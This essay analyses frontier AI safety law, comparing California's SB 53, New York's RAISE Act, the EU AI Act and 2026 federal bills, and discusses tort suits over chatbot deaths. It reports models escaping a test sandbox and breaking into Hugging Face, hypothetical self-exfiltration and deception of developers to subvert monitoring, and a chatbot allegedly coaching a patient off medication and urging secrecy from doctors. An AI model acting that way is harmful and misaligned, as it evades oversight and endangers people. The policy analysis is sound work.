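- All of that harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a human did it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft.

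Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would meet the threshold. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. The law also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model.

The requirement that the model act without human oversight narrows the law considerably. If attackers used a model to shut down an electric grid but supervised it closely throughout, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. The weapons category has no such limit and applies even if a terrorist directs every step.

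### What developers must publish and report

Each large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The law lets the company decide what the framework says on each topic. For example, a developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to hire any. The developer can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

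When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report on matters such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from internal use of its models.

All frontier developers, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

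1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

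Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a breach of these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

If employees who work on these risks tell the Attorney General about a breach of the law or a substantial danger to the public, the developer may not punish them for it. They can sue if it does.

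In Ramakrishnan's example, even the basic regime costs $10 million, so a single $1 million fine would not persuade a purely self-interested company to adopt it. The state also could not use the fine to require a particular regime, because each developer chooses its own. The penalty mainly gives companies a reason to keep their promises and be honest about them.

### New York and the European Union

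In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, with two rules that SB 53 lacks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It would also have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

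Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They replaced the act's central provisions with the definitions and most of the duties in California's law. They also removed the ban on unreasonable risk and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

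New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, still differs from California's law in giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and in creating an office, funded by large developers, within the Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules and consider new reporting requirements, so New York's law could become stricter without another vote in the legislature. Illinois went further on verification with Senate Bill 315, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors.

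The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers more models than the American laws and sets no casualty threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can designate other models. Systemic risk is the risk that a highly capable model will have large effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents.

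Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. But the duty to mitigate comes from the Act, so a company cannot avoid it by writing a modest plan. The fines are also much larger, up to €600 million for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover.

| | California SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties |
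|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some cheaper models derived from these | Over 10^26 operations | Presumed above 10^25 operations; others by designation |
| **Companies with the fullest duties** | Revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Revenue over $500 million | Any provider of a covered model |
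| **Harm threshold** | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages | Same as California | No numerical threshold |
| **Main duties** | Publish and follow a framework; publish transparency reports; report incidents | Publish a safety protocol; put safeguards in place; do not deploy at unreasonable risk; report incidents | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement about ownership | Test models; assess and mitigate risks; secure models; report incidents |
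| **Time to report an incident** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
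| **Effective date** | January 1, 2026 | 90 days after signing; replaced in March 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

### Three cases at the edge of the definitions

Suppose a terrorist makes a chemical weapon with expert help from a frontier model, and the attack kills forty people and seriously injures nobody else. The toll is below California's threshold, so the developer probably has no duty to report the attack. The state could argue that a catastrophic risk materialised because the weapon might easily have killed more people. However, the law does not specify whether a risk can materialise in part.

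The developer's framework still applies, because it covers what the model could do, regardless of how many people died. If the developer had promised to test for chemical-weapons knowledge but had not, the Attorney General could seek a fine. If the model had instead escaped the developer's control and killed the same forty people, the developer would have to report it, because one injury is enough in the loss-of-control category. The amended New York act works the same way, with a shorter deadline. In the EU, a single death can be a serious incident if an AI system led to it, even indirectly, so the provider would have to report the attack.

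Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to 500 people in separate conversations, and all of them die. The death toll is ten times California's threshold, but the threshold applies to a single incident, and each of these incidents killed only one person. Bad medical advice is also not on the law's list of conduct, so the law would not treat the risk as catastrophic even if all 500 people had read the same message on the same day.

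The developer would have to report the deaths only if the chatbot's behaviour counted as a loss of control, a term the law does not define. It would still have had to publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, which might have included a warning about medical advice. The families would have to rely on existing law.

New York's original act did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so the state could have added together the deaths from careless medical advice. But the act covered only weapons and autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, and the advice would probably not have qualified. Under the EU Act, each death could require a report.

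If a model breaks out of its developer's network and copies itself to outside servers, but engineers shut it down before anyone is hurt, California's loss-of-control category does not apply, because it requires an injury. The developer must report the escape only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls and the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An escape through a security gap that someone had left open might therefore not have to be reported.

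The company would still have to do whatever its framework requires in such an event. It would also have to include the escape in its next summary to the state if the escape was part of any assessment it made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

New York's original act was much better at covering incidents in which nobody was hurt. It required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own initiative, its weights escaped or important controls failed, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments replaced its definition of a reportable incident with California's. The EU Act defines a serious incident by harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The EU's voluntary code is broader and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a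 model copies its own weights elsewhere.

In a similar case in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not think the event met SB 53's reporting threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the law covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophe, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

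The first reason leaves out the deception category, which doesn't require an injury. The second is too broad because the exclusion applies to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI's test was meant to measure how well its models could hack. So whether SB 53 required a report should have depended on whether the models deceived OpenAI and whether that deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

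### How far the laws are prospective

The duties to publish a framework, assess models and summarise the results all apply before anyone is hurt. Incident reporting mostly comes later, because three of California's four kinds of incident require an injury or other harm to have happened already. These reports can still help prevent further harm, especially in the loss-of-control category, where one person's injury could warn the state long before a disaster. But the state may not hear about near misses unless they involve deception.

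This gap weakens the law at its main task. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence on which lawmakers can base later policy. Acting too early could lock in bad rules, while waiting could leave the public exposed. The paper adds that risks once thought hypothetical have become documented concerns, such as models breaking into outside databases, and that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The public will learn less than the state does, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals and summaries, starting in 2027.

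In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by November 16 how to extend the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters reported. He also wanted proposals by that date for outside evaluators at AI companies and independent checks on their frameworks. OpenAI had already called for a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could compromise another organisation's security. The law would then apply at the stage when the Hugging Face break-in began.

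### The first alleged breach

In February 2026, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards against misalignment, such as measures to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to receive that rating. According to the group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the rating should have triggered those safeguards.

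OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI conceded that its framework was ambiguous on this point and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It had no definitive test for this ability, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks without help.

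If the Midas Project is right about what the framework meant, an honest misreading may not excuse OpenAI. SB 53 excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. But the dispute arose only because OpenAI had promised particular safeguards. A company that promises less, or words its promises more vaguely, has less to breach. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

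The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The accusation against OpenAI fits that prediction, since it came from an outside group that had compared two public documents. Outsiders cannot make that comparison for a model a company uses only internally, because the company sends its summaries of the risks from that use to the state in confidence.

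California relied on older law when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the other for public nuisance.

### Compensation and feedback

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, criticises this style of lawmaking in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). She calls it risk regulation because it treats the harms of AI as risks to assess and reduce. She objects that it does not compensate injured people and lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide. People can sue over injuries that officials did not expect, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents about what went wrong.

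SB 53 gives no money to the victims of a catastrophe, even if the developer ignored its own framework. New York's act expressly denies private parties a right to sue over violations. Defenders can reply that these laws are not meant to compensate victims. Both laws leave existing rights and remedies in force. This is a fair answer for anyone who can win under existing law, but it does not help the families in the medical-advice case if their lawsuits fail.

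Regulators cannot learn much from lawsuits about a catastrophe that has never happened, so they have to learn from tests, whistleblowers and close calls. Under SB 53, the state collects some of this information, and a state agency must review the law's main definitions every year. But the law's reporting rules leave out many of the events the state could learn most from. Five hundred separate deaths could lead to 500 lawsuits without requiring a report. If a model escapes without hurting anyone, the law may not require a report either, and there may be no injured person who could sue.

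## When the government may act before anyone is hurt

SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own safety plan, but it gives the state no express power to hold back a model that looks dangerous. A legislature can go further. It can let officials:

- demand information, such as test results
- fine a company for breaking a duty, even if the breach hurt nobody
- ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it
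- require companies to get approval before they release a model
- order a company to halt a model without first going to court

An approval requirement and a power to halt can both keep a model off the market. If officials do nothing, a company that needs approval has to wait, while one that faces only a power to halt can go ahead. To stop it, officials must learn of the danger and act in time. Injunctions also depend on officials acting, but the officials must convince a judge as well, which takes longer but protects the company from a careless or hostile regulator.

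### How SB 1047 changed before the veto

The July 2024 version of California's SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek a fine for a violation that had hurt nobody. The fine for a first violation could have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million for a developer that had spent $100 million. The state could have obtained an order to shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener's statement that summer that the state could sue only after a catastrophe therefore understated the state's powers under the bill.

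Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked Wiener in a letter that July to narrow the bill. The company argued that nobody yet knew the best ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, so officials who wrote requirements in advance would often choose the wrong ones. It wanted developers to write their own safety plans and to be liable if a poor plan led to a catastrophe. Before any harm occurred, the state could have acted only against a developer that had no plan, failed to carry out its plan, misled people about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. The proposal did not solve the problem of developers that could not pay for the damage a catastrophe caused.

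Wiener accepted much of what Anthropic wanted. Amendments in August dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". The Attorney General could now seek the large fines only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The state could still ask for an injunction before anyone was hurt, and the bill still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

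After those changes, a developer that skipped its tests risked a court order but usually not a large fine. This weakened the bill where liability is weakest, which is when a company could never pay for a disaster. A fine for skipping a precaution can influence even that company, whereas an injunction makes it do what it should have done already and costs it little more.

Anthropic told Newsom in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though the company was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, but agreed with Wiener in his veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.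 He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

So Newsom accepted that the state could act before harm occurred, but thought the bill lacked evidence about which models to regulate. His point about small models is a fair criticism of a cost-based threshold. His point about settings is weaker for the risks the bill addressed, since a terrorist can ask for help with a weapon in an ordinary chat window.

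State legislators became more cautious after the controversy over SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the controversy had helped shift several states' bills away from liability and towards transparency.

### The federal proposals of 2026

Four federal proposals from late 2026 would go further than SB 53. All four would give the Department of Commerce the main role, and none is law.

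Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, would leave the decision to a judge. Politico published a leaked copy on October 16, 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that to block a model, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case that the model was dangerous. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had assessed the company. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it.

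A judge would probably hear about that harm anyway, since the government's case would rest on it. The lack of deference matters more, because a judge with no technical training would have to choose between the department's experts and the company's, who may well disagree in a new field. The draft also lets evaluators certify themselves and gives Commerce no power to set standards for them or for the models. Hashim thinks that Anthropic, which had been a target of the executive branch, was trying to protect itself. Self-protection is a reason to want a judge involved, but it does not explain why evaluators should need no licence.

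Anthropic has since moved towards supporting stronger government powers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes an outline that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on November 30. The outline includes independent testing, government authority to block models judged unsafe, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor.

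The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act without a judge. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July 2026, and Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19. She had not released the revised text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision would still let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards.

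Under the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's casualty and damage thresholds match those in California's SB 53, but its list of dangerous conduct is longer because it includes help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available. If people supervised an attack on an electric grid throughout, it would probably count under the bill but would probably fall outside SB 53.

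The text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, the risk has to be present but the catastrophe does not, so a model that could foreseeably help to cause a disaster next year meets the definition today. A court might apply a stricter test because of the word "imminent". The sponsors could settle the matter by stating how soon the harm must be likely.

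*Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the limits that the July version places on this power. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation.

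The July bill would also have given officials more information than SB 53 does. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a loss of control or a theft of model weights, even if nobody was hurt. The very largest developers would have had to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether the expected benefits of their models outweighed the catastrophic risks, and to tell both the organisation and the government how they planned to respond to its recommendations. The bill did not require them to accept every recommendation, but it required Commerce to make rules on when corrective action would be mandatory.

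Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, 2026, would create a licensing system under which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models, as under FRONTIER. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

Under the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities and require a given level of human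 oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model broke into another company's computers during a test, the victim would have a claim against the developer. This rule fits less well when a criminal tells the model to break in, because the user intended the action. The bill would still combine liability with standards, as Shavell recommended.

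SAFE would let the Secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would not apply for 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

| | AEGIS draft | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
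| **Who decides** | A federal judge, on a petition from Commerce | The Secretary of Commerce | A new regulator in Commerce | The Secretary of Commerce |
| **Who tests** | Self-certified outside evaluators | Licensed outside organisations | Outside organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| **Grounds for stopping a model** | A risk that Commerce demonstrates in court | An imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | No approval for release | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger |
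| **Speed** | After a court ruling | On delivery of an order, for 45 days at first (July text) | Automatic until approval | Emergency orders almost at once; most other powers after 18 months |
| **Status in early December 2026** | Company's discussion draft | July version in committee; summary of revision published | Announced December 3 | Discussion draft |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July version of FRONTIER as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision, so SAFE, which Maloy supports, is the only one of the three congressional bills with backers in both parties.

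Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Those majorities are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects pressure for a frontier safety law but considers its scope and timing uncertain.

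### One model under four bills

Suppose a developer has trained a model but not released it. In tests, the model finds flaws in the software that runs electric grids and writes programs to exploit them. The testers think it could help a moderately skilled group do more than $1 billion of damage in one attack. Nobody has been harmed, and no attacker has used the model.

Under Anthropic's October draft, the Commerce Department would have to take the test results to a federal court. The developer could reply that grid operators need the model to find and repair the same flaws, and the judge would have to weigh what the operators would lose if the court blocked the release. Unless the judge granted a temporary order, the developer could release the model during the case. If the developer published the weights, a later victory for the government would achieve very little.

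Under the July text of FRONTIER, the test results alone would not be a reportable incident, because nobody had stolen the weights or lost control of the model. If the developer was large enough to need a verification organisation, that organisation would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer with less than $5 billion in revenue over three years would not need such an organisation, so the government might learn of the danger only from the developer's periodic summaries or a whistleblower.

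Once informed, the Secretary could block the release immediately or issue a narrower order, such as one that let only grid operators use the model. A provisional order and a final one could together last up to 135 days before the Secretary needed a new finding. The Secretary could not issue the order if the testers expected many small break-ins rather than one attack costing over $1 billion, however large the total damage.

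Under MONITOR, the developer would need approval to release the model, so the regulator could refuse it without the government having to discover anything in time. But the approval requirement applies to release, so a developer that kept the model for its own staff might not need permission.

SAFE deals with that case directly, because government evaluators would test the model before employees used it. If the model failed the federal standards, the Secretary could block its release. In the first 18 months, though, the government would have to rely on the emergency power, and the developer could argue that a model locked inside its own network posed no immediate danger. Nobody would have a claim under the liability rule yet, because there would be no victim.

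A fifth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But according to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only systems offered to third parties, so it would not apply to an unreleased model.

### How much evidence to demand

Critics of early intervention say it punishes companies for harms that may never happen. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They think forecasts of AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to justify drastic restrictions, which could themselves do damage by concentrating AI in a few companies. They prefer measures that make society more resilient and would help no matter which forecast is right.

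In the grid example, resilience means repairing the software. That would protect the grid against any model or human attacker, whereas blocking one developer's model does nothing about the next developer's. A temporary hold on the model could give operators time to make the repairs, so the two approaches can work together as long as the hold is short and the operators hear about the flaws.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding more evidence can be a way to avoid regulation. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades calling for more research while the harm from their products grew. In AI, the companies that a law would restrict hold much of the evidence. If lawmakers wait for that evidence before they require anyone to produce it, they may never get it. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to start with rules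 that reveal information, and to require less proof for those rules than for ones that restrict what a company may build.

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) starts from the opposite emphasis, that policy should follow the evidence, but recommends much the same first steps: testing before release, more disclosure, monitoring after release and legal protection for independent researchers. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a Senate bill with a similar aim, would set up a federal testing programme to give Congress data for later regulation. The power to demand information is much less disputed than the power to stop a release.

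They also disagree about what counts as evidence. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, argues that forecasts can count as well as past injuries. Its example is a nuclear weapon, whose effects experts could predict without watching one explode. The example supports the claim that a forecast can be good evidence, but it makes forecasts about AI seem more reliable than they are. Physicists could calculate the energy of a nuclear explosion, but a test showing that a model can exploit a flaw in grid software does not measure how likely an attacker is to obtain the model, use it and get past the operators.

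Suppose that holding back the model for three months would cost the developer and its users $200 million, and that an attack would do $10 billion of damage. The hold is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than two percentage points. If experts' estimates of that reduction range from a tenth of a point to ten points, the same test results can support either holding the model back or releasing it.

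Waiting for better evidence is reasonable if the evidence will arrive before the harm and the government can still act on it. Neither condition is met once a developer has published a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Mistakenly delaying a release is easier to undo, although the developer loses months and defenders go without the model. This favours powers like the provisional order in FRONTIER, which lets the government act on incomplete evidence but requires it to justify the order again within weeks. It is a weaker argument for licensing, where a mistaken refusal may last until the company can prove the regulator wrong.

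The complaint about punishment also fits SB 1047 better than it fits FRONTIER. Under FRONTIER, a company can be fined for hiding information, breaking the bill's other duties or defying an order, all of which are things it has actually done. A company that obeys an emergency order loses money but has committed no offence. Under SB 1047, even after the amendments, a developer could have owed a fine for releasing a model that posed an imminent threat but had hurt nobody.

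A hold does little good if nobody uses the time to study the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement for testing before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. It also says that with only about five frontier companies, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. FRONTIER relies on private testers and puts a new office in charge of the system. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the July text gave that office no authorised funding or hiring powers, and only 180 days to write the rules the rest of the system depends on.

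## How tort law treats an injury caused by AI

The families in the medical-advice example would have to sue under existing law, and one family has already brought a similar case. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after stopping her seizure medicine. Her parents are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. They allege that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for cutting her dose from 400 milligrams to zero in about 25 days and urged her to hide the plan from her doctors. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model she used.

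A lawyer could attribute a death like Wan's to the developer's carelessness, to a defect in the chatbot, or to both. The table lists what a plaintiff must prove in each kind of claim and the evidence the developer is likely to hold.

| Step | What the plaintiff must prove | What the developer is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty** (negligence) | The developer had to take reasonable care to protect people like the victim | Internal warnings about this kind of harm |
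| **Breach** (negligence) | The developer did not take that care | Test results and records of the decision to release the model |
| **Product** (product liability) | The system counts as a product | Records of how it built and sold the system |
| **Design defect** (product liability) | The design was unreasonably dangerous | Safer designs that it considered, and what they would have cost |
| **Failure to warn** (product liability) | Users needed a warning about a danger that the developer knew of or should have known of | Complaints and reports of earlier incidents |
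| **Causation** (both) | The carelessness or defect led to the injury | Chat logs, monitoring records and the exact version of the model |
| **Damage** (both) | The victim suffered a loss that the law compensates | Usually little, since the victim's side has most of this evidence |

### Negligence

Duty is usually the easiest element to establish when the injury is physical. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American tort law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. The duty extends to anyone an activity foreseeably puts at risk. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a death like Wan's, since it has said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week.

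Breach is harder to prove, because a bad answer does not by itself show that the developer was careless. Wan's parents need to identify something a reasonable developer would have done, such as testing the model on questions about stopping medicines. Courts give weight to industry practice, so the parents' case would be stronger if other developers took a precaution that OpenAI skipped. OpenAI's test results might show whether it knew that the model gave such advice. But plaintiffs usually get such documents only in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, and a judge can dismiss a case before then.

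To prove causation, the parents have to show that Wan would probably have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently. The medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy, and her parents say the level of medicine in her body was a fifth of the therapeutic minimum. OpenAI could reply that she had already decided to stop taking it. The chat log should help settle this because it records who first suggested each step.

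Many victims of AI will have no such log. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's model it was. Deaths that follow long conversations with a chatbot are therefore easier cases for tort law, because the family knows which company to sue and can often read the conversation.

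### Product liability

Product liability focuses on what the developer sold rather than on the developer's conduct, but the plaintiff must first persuade the court that the thing sold is a product. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024, courts had mostly held that software was not a product unless it was part of a physical object. Courts have been even more reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom guide became so ill that they needed liver transplants, but a federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product.

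A chatbot's medical advice is like the contents of the mushroom guide, but the software that produces it is more like a machine. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore try to base their claims on how the developer built the system, not only on what the chatbot told the victim.

Courts use two main tests for a design defect. The first is whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The second weighs the design's risks against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer design the company could have used. Wan's parents base their comparison on OpenAI's published rulebook for its models. Those rules did not let a user override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but they gave lower authority to the guidance against giving regulated medical advice. The parents argue that OpenAI could have made the medical rule just as strict.

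That is strong evidence that OpenAI knew how to write a stricter rule, but it does not show that the model would have followed the rule, or how many useful answers the rule would have blocked. In California, once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which gives the company a reason to produce its own research on the alternatives.

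A plaintiff claiming failure to warn needs evidence that a better warning would have changed what happened. OpenAI could point to its general notices that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Wan's parents could answer that a general notice does little for a patient who gets daily dosing instructions from the chatbot.

Ramakrishnan argues that product liability fits badly when a developer has not sold anything, as when thieves steal a model's weights, or the developer gives them away or uses the model only internally. If researchers asked a model to write a computer worm and the worm escaped from the laboratory, its victims could sue the developer for negligence, but they would struggle to identify a product that had injured them. Laws on catastrophic risk are largely concerned with such events, so negligence is likely to matter more for them than product liability.

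### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first prominent American ruling on a chatbot death came from a federal court in Florida. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users create characters and chat with them. He felt that he had fallen in love with one named after Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), his mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the company neither alerted her nor offered him help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

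Garcia sued Character Technologies, which ran the app, along with its two founders and Google. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* lists her claims as product liability, negligence, wrongful death, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment and breach of Florida's consumer-protection statute.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. In its motion, quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, the company compared the suit to failed cases over music, films and video games and argued that the First Amendment protected the public's right to receive the chatbot's words. It also argued that product liability did not apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas", and that Garcia had not identified any legal duty the company owed.

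In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas or words in the conversations. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

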